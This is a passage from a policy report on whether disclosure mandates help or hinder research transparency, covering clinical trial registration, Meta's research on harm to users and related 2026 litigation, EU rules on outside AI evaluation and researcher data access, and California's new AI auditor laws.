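This is suggestive, but it can't prove that registration caused the fall. Registration began for all the trials at the same date, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused it. Kaplan and Irvin rule out one explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with better treatments, since about the same share used placebos in both periods. Other changes could also explain the fall. Many of the early trials measured blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which a drug can change more easily than it can prevent deaths, while most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. Standard care had also improved, so new drugs had less to add. The findings also provide little evidence about the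 duty to post results, because most of these trials were published before it existed.

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom dealt with the problem of comparing different drugs by using separate trials that compared the same psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three with other funding, according to ScienceBlog.

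The drugs are identical, so the result can't be explained only by companies sponsoring trials of better drugs. But sponsors weren't assigned at random, so company trials could still differ in ways the data don't record. Oostrom found that selective publication was an important cause of the gap and that the differences she could observe didn't explain it. She thinks registration may help. According to Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect*, she recommends keeping industry money, which trials need, and requiring publication of every result.

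AI companies also test their own products and choose which results to release. Oostrom's study suggests that a published record can mislead even when each experiment is honest, though it doesn't show that AI companies skew their findings to the same degree.

### What could carry over to AI research

A clinical trial has a clear beginning, a planned outcome and a last patient visit, so a law can set an exact deadline for results. Much AI research has none of these. An engineer may run hundreds of small tests in a week, change the question halfway through and abandon most of the work. Registering all of it would make the useful findings hard to find. Trial law avoids a similar problem by exempting phase 1 studies, but an AI law that exempted early work might fail to cover dangers that arise before a model's release.

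A duty could more sensibly begin with studies that resemble trials. Suppose a company plans to give 20,000 users a chattier version of its assistant for eight weeks and see whether they become lonelier. It could register the study in advance, name loneliness as the main outcome and say how it will analyse the answers. It would then be much harder for the company to report only that users enjoyed the conversations or, as Meta did, to apply a stricter statistical test to harms than to benefits. Advance registration could also work for safety tests that a company must finish before releasing a model.

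Registration would also help outsiders notice when findings go unpublished. They could see that a study had ended and that its results were late without an employee telling them. They can't see this when a paper never gets through publication review.

Letting companies delay publication for a limited time would partly meet their objection about competitors. Results on an unreleased model could stay confidential until the model's release or the end of a fixed period, whichever came first. This would improve on Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, which bars publishing results on internal-only models, with no publicly stated end date. Six months might be reasonable, but two years would be too long because a company may have replaced the model several times by then. A finding about an urgent danger would need a faster route, and details that could help an attacker might need to stay secret for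 longer.

Legislators could also avoid the FDA's difficulties by making each company declare publicly which of its studies the law covers, and by setting an automatic late fee. To protect researchers as well as readers, they could give the scientists who did a study the right to post its results themselves if the company missed the deadline.

The FDA's control over sales is the hardest part of trial law to copy. A drug company must run trials to get its product approved, even if it fears the results. An AI company generally needs no such approval, so it could avoid having to publish embarrassing results by not running the studies.

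## Meta's research on harm to users: whether disclosure makes companies stop looking

A company that must reveal bad findings can avoid having any by not looking for them. This is a serious objection to publication mandates, because if a mandate ended the research, both the public and the company would know less. Meta's history shows that the temptation to stop looking is real. After its research on teenagers leaked in 2021, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked senior colleagues whether the company should keep studying harm to users.

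### Why a company may prefer not to know

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modeled a company's choice of whether to test its product for risks. To illustrate the main idea with a simplified example and invented numbers, suppose a safety test costs $1 million. A good result brings in $4 million in extra sales. A bad result, which has a 30% chance, costs the company $10 million if the public learns of it. A company that doesn't test gains and loses nothing.

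| $ million | The company may hide a bad result | The company must disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from a good result | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 |
| Expected loss from a bad result | 0 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Cost of the test | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1.8 | −1.2 |

The company runs the test if it may hide a bad result, but not if it must disclose whatever it finds, because it would then expect to lose $1.2 million by testing.

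The outcome depends on the numbers assumed. If a disclosed bad result cost $5 million, the company would still expect to gain $0.3 million and would test despite the mandate. The decision also depends on how likely the company thinks a bad result is. With a $10 million loss, it would test under the mandate only if it put that chance below about 21%, but if it could hide the result, it would test at any chance up to 75%. A disclosure mandate would therefore mostly discourage tests of products the company already suspects, which are the tests the public most needs.

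Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A mandate lets customers use everything companies know, while voluntary disclosure leads companies to find out more. But the advantage of voluntary disclosure in their model comes entirely from companies sharing good news with customers who would otherwise have avoided a safe product. Companies in the model never volunteer bad news, so customers learn of damaging findings only under a mandate, even though it may produce few of them.

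### What the model assumes

In the model, outsiders can't tell whether a company ran a test, so a company hiding a bad result looks the same as one that never tested. Customers become somewhat suspicious of silent companies, but not enough to make hiding pointless. If customers could see that a test had taken place, they would take silence as bad news. The company with the least bad hidden result would then gain by publishing it, and so would the next, until nearly every result was public. Registering studies in advance, as drug companies must, would make hiding harder in the same way.

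A disclosure mandate works only if officials can sometimes discover that a company has a result, so the government has to know more than customers do. Polinsky and Shavell think this is realistic because governments can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath.

Disclosure discourages testing more in the example than in their model. In the model, customers already allow for a product's average risk, and a company can adjust its price to what it learns. Information is therefore always worth something to the company, before subtracting the cost of getting it, and a disclosure mandate reduces testing but doesn't end it. In the example, even a free test would lose the company $0.2 million. That could happen if disclosure brought extra losses, such as from lawsuits or a scandal, or if customers had wrongly assumed that the product was safe.

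In the model, the two disclosure rules would have the same effect if companies were liable to every injured customer, even when the company was not at fault. Customers wouldn't worry about risks they would be compensated for, and companies would still want to know the risks so they could set prices.

The model also assumes that companies can't change a product after they learn how dangerous it is. Real companies often can, which gives them a reason to test even if they must publish the results. Being able to fix products also makes lost research more harmful, since a company that doesn't look can't fix the problems it would have found.

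### Adding a duty to test

A separate duty to test removes the option of staying ignorant. Suppose the law in the example also fined a company $3 million for skipping the test. The company would still lose $1.2 million by testing, but the fine would be larger, so it would test and publish. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, it should make companies disclose the results.

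Regulators know too little to write perfect testing requirements. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

A loosely written duty would also reward bad tests. If the company in the example chose a test that missed half of all bad results, it would report good news 85% of the time and expect to gain 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 10 − 1 = $0.9 million. It would run that test even without the threat of a fine, and customers would trust the product more than they should. Someone other than the company therefore has to set or check the testing method. California's SB 53 leaves that method to each AI developer.

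### The 2021 leak and Meta's response

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and shared them with regulators, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*, which began reporting on them in September 2021. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure was based on self-reports about Instagram from girls who already felt bad about their bodies, so it didn't measure the app's effect.

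Meta replied that the same research covered twelve problems, and that on the other eleven, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. It later published two of the slide decks with its own notes. In *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple*, Vanian (2021) reported that Zuckerberg accused critics of trying to "selectively use leaked documents to paint a false picture". He had some reason to complain, since a slide is easy to misread without the study behind it, but Meta could have published the full studies years earlier.

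Hughes and Swift (2026) report in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* that Zuckerberg privately asked his senior team that September whether to stop research on harm to users' mental health. In an email to two of his top executives, Sheryl Sandberg and Nick Clegg, he wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" (quoted in 9to5Mac). This is close to the reasoning in the economic model, except that Zuckerberg was also comparing Meta with a company that did less of this research.

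Meta executives discussed centralising the research, outsourcing it or disbanding some of the teams, and favoured centralising it, according to Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research*. Centralising could have kept the research going with fewer people able to leak it, but it would also have made studies easier to stop, because fewer managers would have needed persuading. Meta says it remains committed to transparent research.

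### Lawyers and studies of young users

In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about research on the company's virtual reality products. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee that month. The documents reportedly showed that Meta tightened its rules on sensitive research, including research on children, within weeks of Haugen's leak. The company suggested that researchers describe their findings more vaguely or involve its lawyers, whose communications it can often keep out of court.

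The researchers also alleged that Meta had ordered them to delete evidence that adults had sexually propositioned children, and had stopped collecting data that showed children under 10 using its products, according to Improve the News' *Meta Faces Whistleblower Claims Over VR Child Safety Research*. Meta said the researchers had combined a few examples into a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also said privacy law required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

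The privacy explanation is plausible for a recording of a child, but a researcher could still keep an anonymous note of what the child said. The 180 studies show that Meta kept doing research, but not which questions lawyers removed or how many results reached anyone outside the company.

A separate case lent some support to the researchers' account. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta couldn't use lawyer-client confidentiality to withhold certain advice about its research on teenagers, because the lawyers appeared to be trying to limit the company's liability by limiting the research. Meta called the discussions routine and said nobody had destroyed any findings.

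If the allegations are accurate, Meta kept researching harm to users but made the results harder for a court to obtain, an option the simple model leaves out. A publication mandate would have to anticipate this, for example by covering a study's results whether or not a lawyer had commissioned the study.

### Project Mercury

In a 2020 study code-named Project Mercury, Meta and the survey company Nielsen examined what happens when people stop using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to a court filing by American school districts, described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta did no further work on the study and didn't publish the results. One employee allegedly compared staying quiet to tobacco companies "doing research and knowing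 cigs were bad" and telling no one.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. In a longer explanation that LegalReader quotes, he said the study was a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome expectation effects, and that it failed. People who think Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better after quitting because they expect to.

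This is a real difficulty, because people who quit Facebook know they have quit. Meta seems to have raised it at the time. The school districts complain that the company dismissed the results as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about Meta, but that is much the same objection, since bad press could create the expectation. A Meta researcher nevertheless insisted that the study showed a causal effect on how much people compared themselves with others.

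A flawed pilot is a good reason to run a better study rather than abandon the question. Meta could also have published the results with a warning about expectation effects. A law like the one for clinical trials would have required it to publish them within about a year. Instead, the public learned of the study five years later, and only because of a lawsuit.

The school districts also allege that Meta told Congress it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, despite its own research. Project Mercury alone doesn't prove that statement false, because the reported results are about people who stopped using Facebook, not teenage girls in particular. Stone says the lawsuit relies on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

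Meta was meanwhile taking part in research on the 2020 US election that it had promised not to control. Two professors chose fifteen other outside researchers to work with Meta's staff, and Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) states that neither the company nor its researchers had authority to restrict the findings. In 2025 members of the project reported that people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the election felt slightly better than people who left for only one, by 0.06 standard deviations on a scale of happiness, depression and anxiety. This small effect was in the same direction as Project Mercury's. Both groups had quit for at least a week, which should reduce but not eliminate the influence of participants' expectations on the result.

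Critics took the phrase "independence by permission" from Michael Wagner, who observed the election project from outside. In his *Science* article of that name, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but not a model for future work between companies and universities. He discussed the article in an interview in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta kept its promise, as far as he could tell, but it had been free not to make one and can decline to join another such project.

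### The trials and settlements of 2026

In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harm to young people, according to Newsday's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). On 18 August a federal trial began in California, where four states accused the company of designing its apps to keep children hooked and misleading the public about the risks. One whistleblower testified that Zuckerberg had ignored calls to put children's safety first, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*.

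The trial was due to last through October, but Meta settled after little more than a week. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the agreement covers claims by 47 states. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that only $12 billion is guaranteed. Meta will owe about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments. The settlement still needed a court's approval when the California Attorney General announced it.

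Meta must limit teenagers' use of its apps at night, hide like counts by default and check users' ages more reliably. An independent auditor, whom Meta and the states must both approve, can question staff and examine raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it. The auditor has much of the access that embedded evaluators want at AI companies, and that access is legally enforceable.

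However, the auditor's job is to check whether Meta carries out the agreement, and Bansal and Hendrix mention no duty to study harm or publish research. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told them that states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents couldn't judge the data for themselves. Arturo Béjar, a former leader of Meta's child safety work who testified at the trial, wanted someone independent to measure the harm young people experience.

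Meta has also defended secrecy in court. According to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, a senior data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't release its research on users because the earlier leak had shown that people would misinterpret and misrepresent it. People did misread some of the leaked research, but the leak consisted of fragments. Complete studies with their methods would be harder to misrepresent. Meta was willing to risk misrepresentation with the election research.

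More documents became public in October. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, they show Meta rejecting its own employees' efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health, while planning to turn academics against Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for harming teenagers. O'Connor (2026), who co-wrote the earlier work with Bak-Coleman on Meta's uneven statistical tests, is more worried by the explicit plans she finds to bias how studies were designed, which she discusses in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* If she has read the documents correctly, Meta was interested in weak tests that were less likely to produce unfavorable results, and a duty to publish wouldn't prevent it from using them.

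On 30 October, Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported that Meta had settled with another young plaintiff during a trial. Such settlements compensate plaintiffs without a ruling on what Meta's research showed. No court appears to have ruled on whether the company ended Project Mercury for scientific reasons or to avoid bad news.

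### Why a leak differs from a mandate

Meta's reaction to Haugen is weaker evidence against mandates than it may seem, because a leak exposes one company, without warning and often without context. Zuckerberg could envy Apple only because Apple was free not to study harm to its users. If every large platform had to run the same study and publish it in the same form, no company could gain an advantage over its rivals by avoiding the research, and readers could compare the results.

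A law that required disclosure but not testing would be much more like the leak, because it would still hurt companies that looked for harm and found it, but not those that never looked. Zuckerberg's email is a reason to worry that such a law would discourage AI companies from testing.

Meta's record doesn't show that secrecy protects research either. Project Mercury began a year before Haugen's leak, when Meta had little reason to expect outsiders to see the results, and it still ended after a pilot. Meta's in-house research on harm depended on executives who could narrow, move or end it, as critics of voluntary safeguards would expect.

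It is hard to tell how much research Meta gave up after 2021. The best evidence would be yearly counts of the studies that staff proposed, that managers approved and that were published. Nobody outside the company appears to have these counts. Meta's figure of nearly 180 studies covers one division, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

Lawsuits create a similar incentive to avoid research, because it is easier to prove that a company misled people if its own files describe the danger. The school districts' allegations against TikTok, Google and Snapchat were less detailed than those against Meta, perhaps because those companies had written less down, though they may also have behaved better. Even if they had fewer damaging documents, they still faced lawsuits. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube,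 TikTok and Snap all settled with a Florida teenager, who then dropped his case against Meta days before the trial.

Legislators could reduce the legal risk companies face when researching harm to their users. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove that a company was at fault, partly because companies might otherwise put off repairs. A law could give similar protection to findings that a company publishes promptly and acts on. Injured users would lose some useful evidence, so the protection should not extend to anything the company hid.

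## European Union law on outside evaluation and researchers' access to data

European Union law gives people outside AI companies two ways to study their products. The AI Act, together with a voluntary code, pushes developers of the most capable models to let independent evaluators test them. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, lets approved academics demand internal data from the largest platforms and search engines, and will cover ChatGPT from January 2027. If a platform objects that the data are secret, a public official rather than the platform settles the dispute. But by mid-September 2026, officials had not approved any applications for internal data.

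### What the AI Act and its code require

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, but may use its own staff for the evaluation.

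The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the expectation that companies will bring in outside evaluators. Signing the code helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, but it isn't conclusive proof. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that don't sign can demonstrate compliance in another way.

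The code provides for outside evaluation before and after a model's release. A summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes the access evaluators should get before release.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the tests need, such as the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards | Free use of the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards |
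| Exceptions | The model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or the company can't find a qualified evaluator | The model is similarly safe to one already assessed |
| Publication | Confidentiality agreements still apply, and available reports go to the EU's AI Office | The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days |

The company decides whether a model is similarly safe to an earlier one, but must justify that decision to the AI Office. The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is easier to abuse. A company could offer terms so restrictive that every good evaluator refuses them and then report that nobody was available.

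After release, evaluators get unusually good protection, because the company promises not to sue them or cut off their access over their tests or findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure may delay publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks) only in exceptional cases, such as when making a finding public would materially increase the danger.

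This is close to a publication right, and is clearer than Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, which has no publicly stated limit on delay. But it covers models already on the market, not those a company uses only internally. The company also chooses the evaluators, though it must publish its selection criteria.

The promise is also weaker than a law. Suppose a company that signed the code sues an evaluator over a critical report. The evaluator could complain to the AI Office, but the code gives them no obvious right to take the company to court. The Commission can fine companies for breaching the Act but not the code, so to impose a fine it would probably have to argue that the company could no longer assess its risks properly. A company can also stop following the code, though it would then have to explain how it was meeting its duties under the Act.

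### Who signed and what the AI Office has enforced

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI are among the signatories, according to a Commission list quoted by AI for Less Suffering. Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that other parts of the rules would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far.

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code does go beyond the Act in expecting outside evaluation, which the Act does not explicitly require. However, Meta still has to comply with the Act, and without the code it has less guidance on how to do so.

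The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A company can lawfully turn away METR or Apollo, but not these experts. However, the Commission may order such an evaluation only if the documents it has obtained are insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk.

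Later amendments have not changed these powers. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not its rules for general-purpose models, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. No fine or compulsory evaluation appears to have been made public. Four months is too short to judge the office, but it may struggle to do much testing itself. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European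 Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

### One application for TikTok's data

Article 40 of the DSA lets academics request non-public data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, which in this law include illegal content, harm to children and threats to elections. Every EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where a platform has its EU base decides on the request. In most cases this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered at the time of its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

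In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe what happened to their own application. Their team, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid political content on TikTok had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They requested public posts that they couldn't reliably get through TikTok's research tool. They also wanted internal data, such as which posts users had reported and how TikTok's staff were supposed to enforce its rules.

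The team applied to the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened, and expected Dutch law to apply. But the Dutch coordinator could give only a non-binding opinion, and the Irish coordinator decided the application under Irish law.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) normally gives the coordinator 80 working days to decide. Researchers have to show:

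- that they belong to a research organisation and have no commercial interest in the project;
- who is funding the work;
- why they need these particular data, and for what period;
- how they will keep the data secure and protect people's privacy;
- that they will publish their results free of charge.

On 19 February 2026 the Irish coordinator turned the team down on five of seven counts. The team members worked full-time at universities, but the coordinator found that they had not proved their status as researchers because their documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages it accepts according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. It also found that they had said too little about their commercial independence, data security, choice of data, and how they would publish results without exposing personal information.

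Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for the refusal. They had prepared the application like a request for a research grant, but it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers and security staff. They had also applied before the coordinators published much of their guidance. This is a generous view of the refusal, because two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, and researchers with less experience would probably have done no better. Universities that can't spare a lawyer will be at a particular disadvantage.

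### What happens if a platform objects

The application failed before it reached TikTok, so TikTok never had to respond. If the coordinator had approved the application, TikTok would have received a formal request with a deadline and conditions for keeping the data secure.

TikTok could then have asked for changes within 15 days, but only on the two grounds reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. A platform can object that it doesn't have the data, or that giving access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide access.

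The coordinator has another 15 days to decide. It considers whether the platform has backed up its claim, how likely and serious the harm is, and whether the planned security measures would prevent it. Commercial concerns aren't an automatic reason to refuse access, but they can justify stricter security.

If a platform objects that data on its recommendations would reveal a valuable formula, the coordinator could require the researchers to work on a secure computer system that gives each of them a separate login and records what they open. They could analyse the data there without taking a copy. The platform would have to explain what the data mean, and could not forbid standard analytical tools unless the coordinator's request did so. This is better than redaction because it protects the formula without hiding evidence from the researchers.

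A platform that loses can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline, and if mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands. The platform can also go to court at any time. If every stage takes as long as the rules normally allow, nearly eight months pass between the application and the end of mediation, even without a lawsuit.

The regulation gives the platform no right to approve or edit the researchers' paper. However, the coordinator can take proposed non-disclosure agreements into account when setting the terms of access, and would have to make sure that such an agreement didn't give the platform a veto over the paper. Confidentiality also makes the research harder to check, because the researchers may be unable to show the data to peer reviewers.

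### The record since October 2025

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). An official confirmed in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that nobody had yet obtained any data.

*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk given on 16 September by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. By then, coordinators still had not approved any of the 49 applications for non-public data, although the usual 80 working days had passed, or nearly passed, for all of them. Weller said coordinators question researchers over several rounds before they consider approval, which may explain much of the delay. No approval appears to have been made public since then.

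Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) seem to contradict this in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They write that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using its access to investigate whether Google's AI-generated answers take readers away from news sites, but AlgorithmWatch announced only that it was requesting the data.

Researchers also have trouble knowing what to request. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called the existing ones superficial. Researchers may request data that the catalogues don't list, but most outsiders have to guess what a company holds.

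### The fine on X

Researchers can more easily get data that anyone can see on a platform, such as public posts. They don't need a coordinator's approval, and both nonprofit groups and universities qualify. But they usually apply to the platform itself, which judges requests to study its own service. According to Bruns, some platforms demand more information than the law requires or refuse for reasons that the law forbids.

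In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. It found that X's terms of service barred researchers from collecting public data automatically, and that its application process needlessly obstructed them. The fine also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and poor records of its advertisements.

The following month, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's reasons and called them a "secret censorship decision" (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). The label doesn't fit the findings on research, which concern people's ability to study posts, not the removal of posts. No court ruling on the fine appears to be public.

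The fine shows that the Commission will enforce researchers' access. This makes European law more credible than the American clinical trials law, under which the FDA has apparently never fined anyone. But the Commission has not yet had to enforce a request for internal data.

### ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot in that category. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Researchers could then ask, for example, how ChatGPT chooses and ranks its sources and whether its search results mislead voters.

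It is less clear whether researchers could study ordinary conversations. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many people use the chatbot without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If the Commission agrees, researchers might be able to request records of how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Strauss and colleagues found that only the companies hold this kind of data. If the Commission doesn't agree, researchers may not be able to get the most important data about the chatbot.

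### Whether officials should settle secrecy disputes

In principle, a coordinator is a better judge than the company of what should stay secret, because a public official gains nothing by protecting the company's reputation. The coordinator must also follow published criteria, and a court can review its decision.

Coordinators don't appear to have settled any trade-secret disputes so far, because no application had reached that stage by September. They may also be too cautious, since a coordinator who approves a project will probably be blamed if the data leak, while few people will notice if a useful study is rejected.

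Company agreements have been much faster than Article 40, which is too slow for urgent safety investigations. METR published its report on the Hugging Face breach the month after OpenAI disclosed the breach, whereas Article 40 had produced no internal data in almost eleven months.

The two approaches could work together. A company could admit evaluators quickly under its own agreement, and an official could decide any dispute over what they publish. In METR's work at Anthropic, for example, an official could have checked whether each redaction protected a secret and whether METR could have published a less detailed version. The official would need technical advice, a short deadline and enough staff to meet it, because Ireland's experience suggests that a good procedure is of little use without them.

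### Why company researchers still can't publish

Neither the AI Act's code nor Article 40 gives employees a right to publish. The code protects independent external evaluators, and Article 40 requires applicants to be independent of commercial interests, which rules out a company's own staff. EU whistleblower law protects employees who report breaches of the AI Act, but not those who simply publish an unwelcome finding.

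Article 40 could still help some internal findings reach the public. The data that outsiders may request include the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a feature to different users and compares what happens. If an OpenAI test showed that a new version of ChatGPT's search sent more users to unreliable medical sites, an academic could request the results and publish them without the company's permission. But the academic would first have to suspect that the test existed. The employees who ran it could tell the academic what to request, but Article 40 wouldn't protect them if they did.

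## State-recognised auditors and legal protection for outside researchers

Several American schemes give outside scrutiny some legal backing but leave companies a large say in whether it happens. California will officially recognise organisations fit to assess AI systems, but no company has to hire one. Researchers have asked AI companies not to sue or ban people who test their products in good faith. Consumer-protection law can make some of a company's public promises legally binding. These schemes have far more visible support than a legal right for company researchers to publish.

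### How California will recognise verifiers

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a special status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 regulates AI auditors more widely. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework". SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's Government Operations Agency has another year to write the rules.

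Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), companies, nonprofits and universities can apply to be verifiers. They must describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Verifiers can't depend on those companies for management or operations, and the companies can't control the verifiers' conclusions.

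Verifiers may charge the companies they assess, but only at reasonable market rates, and the payment can't depend on the result. A company therefore can't offer a bonus for a clean report, but it can hire a different verifier the next year. The risk of being replaced would put pressure on a verifier that earns most of its income from one developer, even at market rates. The agency could limit such dependence, because under SB 813 it must consider whether financial relationships affect a verifier's judgement.

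The agency can suspend or end a verifier's status for reasons such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. An AI company can't take that status away after a critical report. But it can deny the verifier access to its models, staff or records, because SB 813 gives verifiers no right to that access.

### What an audit covers and who sees it

Both laws define a "covered AI audit" as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows the safety framework it published under SB 53 would probably count, but studying whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier would not, unless a state law required the company to control that risk.

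SB 813 expressly provides that no company has to hire a verifier or undergo a covered audit to develop or operate AI in California. AB 1405 regulates how auditors work but doesn't require anyone to commission an audit. So companies decide whether to be audited unless another law requires it.

AB 1405 is stricter about who may do the work. The agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors have to follow these rules:

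- They may not audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.
- They may not audit their own work, such as a safety process they designed for the company.
- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it.
- An audit firm may not assign people who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the company in the subject of the audit.

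An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law drops this restriction, so an auditor can start negotiating for a job with the company within days of giving it a favourable report. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

The auditor must give the company a report containing the results, the evidence, any suggested repairs and the limits of the audit, including any important material the auditor couldn't see. Neither law requires anyone to publish this report or send it to the state. Verifiers report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods, funding and governance, but not on what they found in a particular company.

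A company could therefore commission an audit and keep an unfavourable result to itself. Auditors must keep the evidence for at least ten years, which could later help the attorney general or an injured customer. The enacted version of AB 1405 omits an earlier version's ban on auditors disclosing confidential information, but a company can put the same ban in its contract with the auditor.

The staff protections cover the auditor's employees, not the AI company's. These employees can tell the attorney general, the Labor Commissioner or the agency that their firm is breaking the auditing rules, and the firm may not punish them for it. For example, if managers removed the section on missing evidence, a junior auditor could report the removal, but the protections wouldn't allow the auditor to publish the section.

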